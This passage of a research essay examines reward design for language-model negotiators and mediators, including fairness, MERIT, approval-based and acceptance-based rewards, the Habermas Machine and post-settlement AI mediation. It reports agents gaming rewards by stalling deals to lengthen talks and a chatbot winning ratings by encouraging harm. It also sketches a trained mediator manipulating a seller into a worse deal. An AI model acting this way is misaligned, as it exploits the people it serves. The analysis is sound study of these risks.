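| Imitation only | 0.06 | 84% |
| Imitation, with a rule to split the difference | 0.23 | 75% |
| Rewarded for its own price | 1.00 | 22% |
| Rewarded for fairness | −0.28 | 68% |
| Rewarded for length | 0.89 | 40% |

The fairness agent got less fair results than the imitator it started from, and it did worse than the other side. The same thing happened in the item-splitting game, where it averaged 4.2 points and people averaged 5.4. A version that chose individual words did better in that game, averaging 5.7 points to people's 5.9, but it was also less fair than its imitator when haggling over prices.

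He and colleagues noticed that the fairness agent, when selling, tended to wait for the buyer to name a price, because it had no access to the buyer's target. That could explain the losses. Without the target, an agent rewarded for an equal outcome has to rely on what the buyer says, and people had good reason to open with a low offer.

The figures also don't measure how fair individual deals were, because the reported gap in every row of the results equals the difference between the two sides' average scores. An agent that scored far above half its partners and far below the other half, by the same margin, would have a gap of zero and appear fair.

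The agent rewarded for its own price failed with people much as Lewis and colleagues' agents had, because the simulated partner it trained with had usually given in when the agent insisted. With each failure scored as −1, the agent averaged about −0.56 with people and the imitator about −0.11, so training on this reward lowered the agent's average reward with people.

The agent rewarded for conversation length also became a hard bargainer, even though its reward did not depend on price. Refusing to settle is one way to keep a conversation going. In one example, the agent asked a person selling a $60 fitness tracker to take $36, asked again after each refusal, and then made a formal offer of $36, which the seller rejected.

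### A buyer's score with a payment for agreement inside it

Newer work has tried to make scores reflect what people want from a negotiation. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, score a buyer on three things:

MERIT = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR

CS is the buyer's share of the range between the seller's cost and the buyer's budget. NP is how far the price fell from the seller's first offer, as a share of the gap between that offer and the seller's cost. AR measures how closely the item resembles the one the buyer wanted. To set the weights, the researchers asked 180 people to choose between pairs of negotiations. The resulting score predicted their choices better than profit alone (0.80 against 0.68, where guessing would score 0.5).

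Suppose a buyer with a budget of $500 wants a camera that cost the seller $400, and the seller first asks for $550. The buyer's agent scores 3.0 if it pays $400, 2.2 at $450, and 1.4 at $500. The score is highest when the seller makes no profit. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their study is mainly about the buyer.

The score also includes a roughly fixed reward for reaching agreement. A buyer who pays $500 is no better off than without the camera, yet the agent receives nearly half the maximum score, mostly for buying the right item. Failed negotiations seem to count as zero, because one method that closed only 4.9% of its negotiations averaged 0.098. An agent trained on this score would have a strong reason to close at the budget limit if it couldn't get a better price.

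Oh and colleagues put the score in the buyer's prompt instead of using it for reinforcement learning, so that the model could estimate how well it was doing as it bargained. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open OpenAI model, the average score in negotiations over several products rose from 0.99 to 1.41. Most of the improvement came from reaching more deals, as the share of negotiations that ended in one rose from 65.3% to 86.6%. The average score per completed deal rose by only about 8%.

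The feedback also changed the models' private reasoning. Models that had written about feigning disinterest without it now estimated the seller's cost from the seller's concessions and calculated what a given price would score. One model then wrote that it needed to make the seller think it might leave. A score based on the other side's limit gives a model a reason to work out that limit, which it also needs to know to apply pressure.

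The researchers separately fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on the negotiations that people had preferred. Deals over several products rose to 93.1%, while results for single products hardly changed. The training conversations came from a simulated market in which either side could mislead the other, but the paper doesn't report whether the fine-tuned model misled sellers more often.

### A judge's score that is zero without agreement

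A judge can also score a deal on its quality. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized language model, on 1,100 invented dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator. Two copies of the model argued from opposing principles, such as keeping costs down and buying the best, but only one copy was trained. After each round, GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed on a concrete plan.

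If the copies agreed within seven rounds, the one that was learning wrote up the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scored it from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", which covers knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Otherwise the score was zero. The algorithm compared eight attempts at each dilemma, so when only some reached agreement, it pushed the model towards whatever had produced agreement.

During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The lowest score in each group of eight attempts rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the highest was soon close to 5. Some of the rise in the lowest score came from having fewer failed negotiations, which score zero. If failures were independent, about half of the groups would have contained at least one at the start of training, and about a fifth at the end.

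The solutions did seem to get better. GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training, judged the trained model's solutions better than the original model's in 57% to 63% of cases. A model trained on the same kind of score without negotiation did worse than the original and tended to produce high-minded but impractical proposals. Anantaprayoon and colleagues didn't test which part of their method made the difference.

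They warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and suggest measuring how well solutions satisfy both sides. Their reward can't measure this, because the judge that sets the score reads only the dilemma and one side's account of the solution. A copy could give up its principle in the first round without lowering the score, as long as the write-up was good. The copies also had no outside options, so refusing to agree was never the right answer.

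### Credit for a justified walk-away

A developer could reward a mediator for stopping when it should, but the simplest version, a fixed reward for every walk-away, doesn't do this. If a deal scores 1 and no deal scores 0.5, the mediator is still rewarded for reaching agreement, only by a smaller margin.

The credit for ending without a deal has to depend on whether a good deal was possible. Suppose the mediator earns 1 for a deal that leaves both parties at least as well off as their outside options, 1 for ending without a deal when no such deal exists, and 0 otherwise. If A and B each have an outside option of 25, a suitable deal always exists, so the mediator never earns the credit for ending without one. It would still press B and propose 75/25, which leaves B with no surplus. The rule only prevents the mediator from pushing B below 25.

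To learn when to stop, the mediator needs practice disputes in which stopping is right. Suppose that in half of them the outside options are 60 and 50, which no division of 100 can satisfy, but the parties overlook these options and accept the same offers as before. A mediator that always proposes 70/30 gets a deal 44% of the time. It earns 0.44 in the half where a deal is right and 0.56 in the other half, where failing to get a deal is correct, for an average of 0.50. A mediator that first asks about outside options, and stops when they add up to more than 100, averages 0.72.

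If every practice dispute had a good solution, asking would earn no extra reward, so the mediator would have no reason to learn to ask. Wei and colleagues' training cases were close to this. But Liu and colleagues' buyer learned to quit because it also practised on negotiations with no good deal.

A harder case is one where a good deal is possible but one party won't accept it. In a sixth of disputes, A will take no less than 75, so any deal A accepts leaves B with 25 or less. The rule gives the mediator a reward of 0 both for failing to reach a deal and for a deal that leaves B with less than 25. The developer could add a reward for stopping in these disputes, but then the mediator would have less reason to try to persuade A to accept less.

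### Choosing statements that people will approve

When a group disagrees about politics, nobody can calculate surpluses, so researchers have used approval instead. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked groups of four or five people in Britain to write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter model drafted 16 statements meant to express a consensus. A second model predicted how much each person would agree with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the best combined prediction.

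To combine the predictions, the researchers used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

*W*<sub>α</sub> = [(*u*<sub>1</sub><sup>1−α</sup> + … + *u*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>1−α</sup>) / *n*]<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

Here *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is person *i*'s predicted agreement, and α sets how much inequality matters. When α is 0, the formula gives the average of the predicted agreements. As α approaches 1, it approaches the *n*th root of their product, which is Nash's measure again. As α grows without limit, it approaches the lowest predicted agreement.

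In more than 70% of comparisons, people preferred the chosen statements to those of models that had only been prompted. When a question had split the group, a statement won at least mild agreement from every member in 41% of cases. When the system secretly left out someone's opinion, that person's agreement with the result was lower by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

The choice of formula did not reliably change average agreement or the strongest dissenter's agreement. Bakker and colleagues suggest that statements chosen by the average already reflected minority views. Alternatively, the 16 drafts from one model may have been too similar for the choice of formula to matter.

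Equalizing approval also differs from equalizing what people get. In the division of 100, suppose each party's approval is its chance of accepting an offer. Average approval is then the same for every split from 60/40 to 80/20. The product of the approvals is the chance of a deal, so it is highest at 70/30. The lower of the two approvals is also highest at 70/30, or at 75/25 if the mediator presses B. Even the most egalitarian formula in the family therefore favours the firm party when it is applied to approval.

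### What happened to minority views

The Habermas Machine, which grew out of this work, replaced the welfare formulas with a simulated ranked-choice election. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, adding up how strongly people like or dislike each option lets them gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings limit this because nobody can rank an option lower than last.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system with more than 5,000 people. In one experiment, a member of each group acted as mediator and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Groups chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the human and machine statements summarized the opinions or whether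 they included the minority's view.

Tessler and colleagues measured the minority's influence by converting opinions and statements into numbers that represent their meaning, then estimating how much each side's opinions contributed to the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement. Members then criticized that statement, and the minority's weight rose to 0.36 in the revised version. The chance to object therefore seems to have helped people whom the first draft had served less well, and a disputant who simply gives in doesn't get that chance.

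People's own views also moved. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. There was no similar change when people only read each other's opinions. The majority grew more often than the minority, in 29% to 32% of discussions compared with 20% to 26%. People who saw more statements leaning towards the majority were no more likely to move that way, which is some evidence that the statements' slant did not simply push people towards the majority.

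These are averages, and they guarantee nothing to a particular minority, as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. The machine's voting rule lets a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose the machine considers 99 neutral drafts that everyone finds interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If 51% of the group prefer the insulting draft, the rule selects it.

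Chooi and colleagues propose giving any group of members a veto in proportion to its size. If 30% of the members all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to a given one, they can veto it. The insulting draft would easily fail this test. In simulations, common voting rules sometimes chose statements that failed it badly. Models asked directly to find common ground usually did well, if they were tuned to the population.

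The veto would protect B in the division of 100, but only if the mediator considers a fair range of proposals. Each party is half the group, so each can veto any split if it prefers more than half of the alternatives. If the alternatives range evenly from 0/100 to 100/0, only 50/50 survives. If the mediator has learned from past deals to consider only splits from 60/40 to 80/20, only 70/30 survives, and B's pliability has affected the result through the list of options. Chooi and colleagues make the general point that participants must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable.

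Other systems may serve minorities less well than the Habermas Machine did. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models summarized 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model was worse at representing the views of people who considered themselves in the minority than the views of everyone else.

Some critics object to making agreement the goal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine puts too much value on agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Alessandro Volpe objects that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* criticizes the designers for building the system to bring people together and then counting convergence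 as success.

Noema's complaint is only partly fair. The system learned from people's ratings of statements, and nobody trained it to change their minds. Tessler and colleagues add that a group statement can set out a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because the process was fair. But a settlement has to specify who pays, so a mediator that earned approval for describing a disagreement well would still have to divide the money.

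### Can pressure win approval?

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments almost never said they felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The machine had little chance to apply pressure, because it never argued with anyone and participants could criticize its statement in private. A mediator that talks to people for an hour and then asks them for a rating has many more ways to influence it. Bakker and colleagues warn that a system able to persuade could learn to argue manipulatively.

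Approval has already failed as a safeguard in settings closer to mediation. Williams and colleagues' chatbot earned high ratings from gullible users by encouraging them to do harmful things. In Anthropic's market, people who got worse prices because their agents were weaker rated their deals just as fair as everyone else rated theirs. Those people weren't under pressure, but their ratings show that people can be content with poor terms when they don't know better ones were available.

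Satisfaction can also depend on how a process feels. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied groups in which senior members had more power than junior ones. When an AI posted its own counterarguments, the juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalized, although interviews showed that seniors often discounted what the AI wrote. When the AI also passed on their private objections in its own words, the juniors wrote more but felt less safe, less influential and less satisfied. A mediator rewarded for satisfaction might therefore learn not to relay objections, even useful ones.

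Parties pressured to settle don't always approve of the agreement. In AgentMediation, accommodating parties settled 97% of the time but were only moderately satisfied. A reward that counted each party's private rating separately could therefore help identify some reluctant agreements.

Ratings also depend on when the parties are asked and what they know. The bicycle seller who settles for $190 might rate the mediator highly that evening, relieved that the haggling is over. A developer could ask her again a week later, after reminding her of the dealer's $200, and base the reward on her second answer.

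## Improving a deal the parties have already made

All of these rewards apply to a mediator who works before the parties have a deal, and who can therefore pressure them with the prospect of ending up with nothing. Howard Raiffa (1985), in *Post-settlement settlements*, proposed bringing in a third party after the parties have bargained as usual and made a binding deal. The third party talks to each of them separately and proposes a replacement, which takes effect only if both accept it.

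Suppose the bicycle seller and the buyer have agreed on $240 without delivery. The third party might propose the earlier trade, $250 with delivery, which leaves both better off. If either refuses, the sale still goes ahead at $240, so nobody can warn the seller that she will lose the sale by saying no.

In *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, Weiss describes an even simpler version in which the parties pause before carrying out the deal and ask each other whether they could improve it. But they may know too little about what the other wants to find an improvement, and a third party can help only if the parties tell it what they want.

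### Why people can say more once the price is fixed

Yang and Nyarko's domain buyer hides her launch deadline while the price is still being negotiated. Once the price is binding, she can safely mention the deadline, because the seller can no longer use it to push the price up. The seller can then admit that he would also like to close quickly, which he had avoided saying for fear of seeming eager.

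Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement experiment by Onderstal and Yang that supports this reasoning. Suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most, and could recommend it before or after an auction set the price. That location was also the cheapest for them to serve, so recommending it before the auction would have let competition drive the price down. Only 42% of bidders recommended it before the auction, compared with 94% of winning suppliers afterwards.

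The change in timing matters because adding a mediator does not by itself make rivals honest, as Fey and Ramsay's theorem implies. Yang and Nyarko argue that disclosure after the first deal may not help the parties but cannot hurt them. That is slightly too optimistic, because the parties still have to divide any gains from the new deal.

Delivery costs the bicycle seller $5 and is worth $25 to the buyer. If both report these figures and the third party splits the gain equally, the price rises by $15 and each is $10 better off. If the seller claims that delivery would cost her $15, the price rises by $20, and she gains $15 while the buyer gains $5. If the buyer also claims that delivery is worth only $12 to him, there appears to be no gain to split, so the third party proposes no change. Bluffing can still cause the parties to miss an improvement, but they keep the original deal.

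Expecting a second stage could also make the parties less honest in the first. *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1992) gives the example of two people dividing food and sports equipment. One of them sometimes strongly wants both, especially the equipment, and sometimes has only a mild preference for the food. If the division followed his stated preferences, he would always claim to want both strongly and would get nearly everything.

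An agreement can discourage this lie by giving anyone who makes the claim a poor mix, such as too much equipment and too little food. Someone with the passion would still accept the mix, but someone who mainly wanted food would do better to tell the truth. If both people know they will correct the mix afterwards, the lie becomes attractive again. Pratt and Zeckhauser conclude that the best agreements of this kind require a commitment not to renegotiate.

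Their result is about agreements designed in advance to reward honesty, and two strangers haggling over a bicycle have no such agreement to undermine. But a milder form of the problem could still arise. A seller who exaggerates the trouble of delivery normally risks losing a trade that would have helped her. If she expects a third party to recover that trade later, she has less reason to be honest.

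### Earlier systems that few people used

Computer systems offered to improve people's deals long before language models existed, but most users declined. In Rangaswamy and Shell's *Using Computers to Realize Joint Gains in Negotiations* (1997), pairs negotiated a simulated sale. Some used Negotiation Assistant, a program that had them put numbers on their preferences, scored each offer, and suggested improvements after they reached a deal. Of the 68 pairs with the program, 29 found a deal that made good use of their different priorities, compared with 4 of the 34 pairs who negotiated face to face or by email.

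Little of that advantage came from the suggestions made after agreement. According to Yang and Nyarko's summary, 14 pairs reached that stage with an inefficient deal, one that left room for a Pareto improvement. Six of them reopened it and three improved it.

A web-based system called Inspire produced similar results on a larger scale. Its users played a bicycle manufacturer and a parts supplier, who had to agree on price, delivery, payment and returns. When a pair settled on an inefficient deal, Inspire showed them up to five efficient alternatives and invited them to keep negotiating, with the existing deal as the worst they could end up with. Cray and Kersten analysed its early users in *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises* (1999), and Gettinger and colleagues (2016) studied more users.

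| Study | Had an inefficient deal | Tried to improve it | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rangaswamy and Shell | 14 pairs | 6 | 3 |
| Cray and Kersten | 318 people | 66 | 40, counting only those who reached an efficient deal |
| Gettinger and colleagues | 163 pairs | 52 | 21 |

In both Inspire studies, only about one in eight succeeded. Cray and Kersten found that users who continued negotiating had made more offers in the original negotiation, but had not found their opponents any friendlier. They couldn't tell whether a long exchange builds momentum or leaves people with a deal they are more eager to improve.

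Yang and Nyarko blame the design of the systems. The programs calculated improvements from preferences people had stated before bargaining, some of which had since changed. Inspire didn't let users update them. To get an improvement, people also had to negotiate again with the same opponent, which Rangaswamy and Shell's participants found uncomfortable.

There may also have been less to gain than the programs calculated. Kersten and Mallory (1998), in *Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation*, argue that people can have good reasons to refuse a supposed improvement. A negotiator who values compassion may not think to list it beforehand, but it may matter to her once she has dealt with the other side. A program that scores only price and delivery will then classify her refusal as irrational, even though she is acting on her values.

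Kersten and Mallory recognise that this argument is hard to test, because if any explanation given afterwards can count as a new criterion, every deal can be made to look efficient. They still conclude that a support system should help people understand their problem, not steer them towards a particular solution. By that standard, a high acceptance rate does not by itself show that a system has served people well.

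### A language model as the third party

In January 2026, Yang and Nyarko ran an experiment that removed most of the work. They recruited 344 people in the United States through Prolific and paired them to negotiate by text. One person in each pair played a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it.

Everyone earned $3, plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how good the final agreement was for them, including its terms other than price. Participants read in the instructions that both people could earn a high bonus, and that anyone who failed to reach a deal would get none. Prolific randomly assigned participants to a control group, whose first deals were final, or a treatment group, whose deals went on to a second stage.

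In that stage, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It had the deal and the negotiation transcript but not the person's confidential instructions, although people could paste in parts of them. It first asked about the person's situation and goals, then raised possible terms. A second GPT-4.1 agent read both interviews and wrote one replacement deal. Each person saw the old and new deals side by side and privately accepted or rejected the new one.

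Both people accepted the replacement in 65 of 75 pairs. In nine pairs only one accepted, and in one pair neither did. The replacement kept the original price in 73 pairs and lowered it in the other two. The median price was $2,500 both before and after.

The changes were in the other terms, which appeared in all 75 proposals but in only 16% of the treatment group's first deals and 10% of the control group's deals. Seventy proposals dealt with when and how to pay, 65 with the transfer of the domain and its fees, and 33 with assurances about the domain or related assets.

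The interviews seem to have ruled out ideas as well as finding them. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, more than any other idea, but only 29 of the 105 people with a discernible view simply wanted it. A deadline for closing the sale was more popular, with 53 of 80 in favour.

People in the treatment group were also happier with the result. The table gives average agreement with each statement on a scale of 1 to 7, among the 319 people who reached a deal and completed the survey.

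| Statement | Control | Treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the final agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 | 0.74 |
| It feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 | 0.71 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 | 0.64 |
| The other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 | 0.35 |
| The agreement is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 | 0.04 |

The 95% confidence interval for the main result, satisfaction with the agreement, runs from 0.38 to 1.11. All the other differences except the last are also statistically significant.

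It is less certain that the new terms caused the improvement. The control group had no interview, so some of the difference could come from getting three minutes of attention, or from the researchers' description of the AI as looking for "win-win improvements". Yang and Nyarko acknowledge this and suggest giving the control group a comparable conversation. Ratings collected minutes after a fictional sale also can't show whether people would have valued the terms later, which is one of the problems with using satisfaction as a reward.

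Yang and Nyarko treat the 65 acceptances as evidence that the model routinely found Pareto improvements. Acceptance suggests that neither side thought it was losing. But the bonus depended partly on terms other than price, so people may have accepted a longer list of terms hoping for a larger bonus. Unlike the Inspire negotiations, the exercise had no points for each term, so the results can't show how much a replacement was worth or which side got most of the benefit.

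The treatment group knew about the second stage before they started bargaining, yet their first deals contained slightly more non-price terms than the control group's. This suggests that they didn't leave everything except price for later, though such terms were rare in both groups. The comparison doesn't test whether knowing about the second stage made people bluff more about price.

### What the first bargain leaves in place

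Fixing the price makes it safer to share information, but it also protects a price that one side got by wearing the other down. Suppose the tired bicycle seller has agreed to $190, although the dealer would have paid her $200. The buyer can refuse any new deal that is worse for him than the $190 one, so the seller can get a higher price only by giving him something in return.

If she adds delivery and they split the gain equally, the price becomes $205. Subtracting $5 for the trouble of delivery leaves her with $200, the amount the dealer had offered before the haggling began. The buyer's surplus rises from $110 to $120. Both gain $10 from the second stage, but the buyer keeps nearly everything she lost in the first bargain.

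Before she agreed to sell, she could fall back on the dealer's $200, but now she has only $190 to fall back on. The procedure could let her cancel the sale if she has a better offer elsewhere, but then the price would no longer be secure, and the buyer would again have a reason to hide how much he wants the bicycle.

Yang and Nyarko report satisfaction for buyers and sellers together, so it isn't clear whether people who did badly in the first bargain benefited as much as those who did well. The second stage can't have corrected many bad prices, since the price almost never changed, though a seller might have received something else of value.

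The procedure also doesn't help people who never reach a deal. Only about 11 of 172 pairs failed to agree in this experiment, but roughly half of Hale and Gratch's disputes over the sports jersey ended in a walk-away. People in disputes like those would still need a mediator during the negotiation, when pressure can do the most harm.

### If the third party were trained on acceptance

The researchers in this experiment prompted GPT-4.1 and did not train it on whether people accepted its proposals. A developer might be tempted to add that training because acceptance is easy to record. The model would then receive a reward of 1 if both parties accepted and 0 otherwise, which would reward it for reaching agreement on the second deal.

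Suppose the buyer and seller have agreed on $240 for the bicycle, the buyer insists on most of any further gain, and the seller will accept almost anything. A model trained this way could propose $246 with delivery, which gives the buyer $19 of the $20 gain and the seller $1. It has no reason to offer the seller more if she will accept that. She is still no worse off than under the first deal, so the second stage limits how much she can lose by agreeing too easily.

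That limit holds only if she recognises a bad proposal and refuses it. If the model uses a private interview to persuade her that a sale without delivery is likely to fall through, she may accept $242 with delivery and end up $3 worse off than before.

A model could also earn the reward without helping anyone, by adding harmless terms that nobody would bother to reject. Adding a promise to pay by bank transfer on Friday would score as highly as finding the delivery trade. In simulated training, the developer knows what each term is worth to each side, and could avoid this problem by basing the reward on the smaller of the two parties' gains over the first deal.

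### Loyalty to two people at once

Yang and Nyarko call their model an "information fiduciary". A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. Here, legal or technical limits would stop the intermediary from using what a person discloses against them.

Lina Khan and David Pozen object to applying this idea to commercial platforms. They argue that a company can't be loyal to its users if it also owes loyalty to its shareholders, and that calling it a fiduciary may mainly help it avoid stricter regulation. Andrew Tuch replies that fiduciary law often deals with people who owe duties to more than one party, and that Khan and Pozen confuse a company's duties with those of its managers. Yang and Nyarko add that their intermediary serves two people in a single transaction and doesn't make money from either person's information.

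That last point holds for a university experiment, but a commercial service would need income. If it charged for each replacement that both parties accepted, it would profit from talking the seller into $242 with delivery, even if it kept everything she said confidential.
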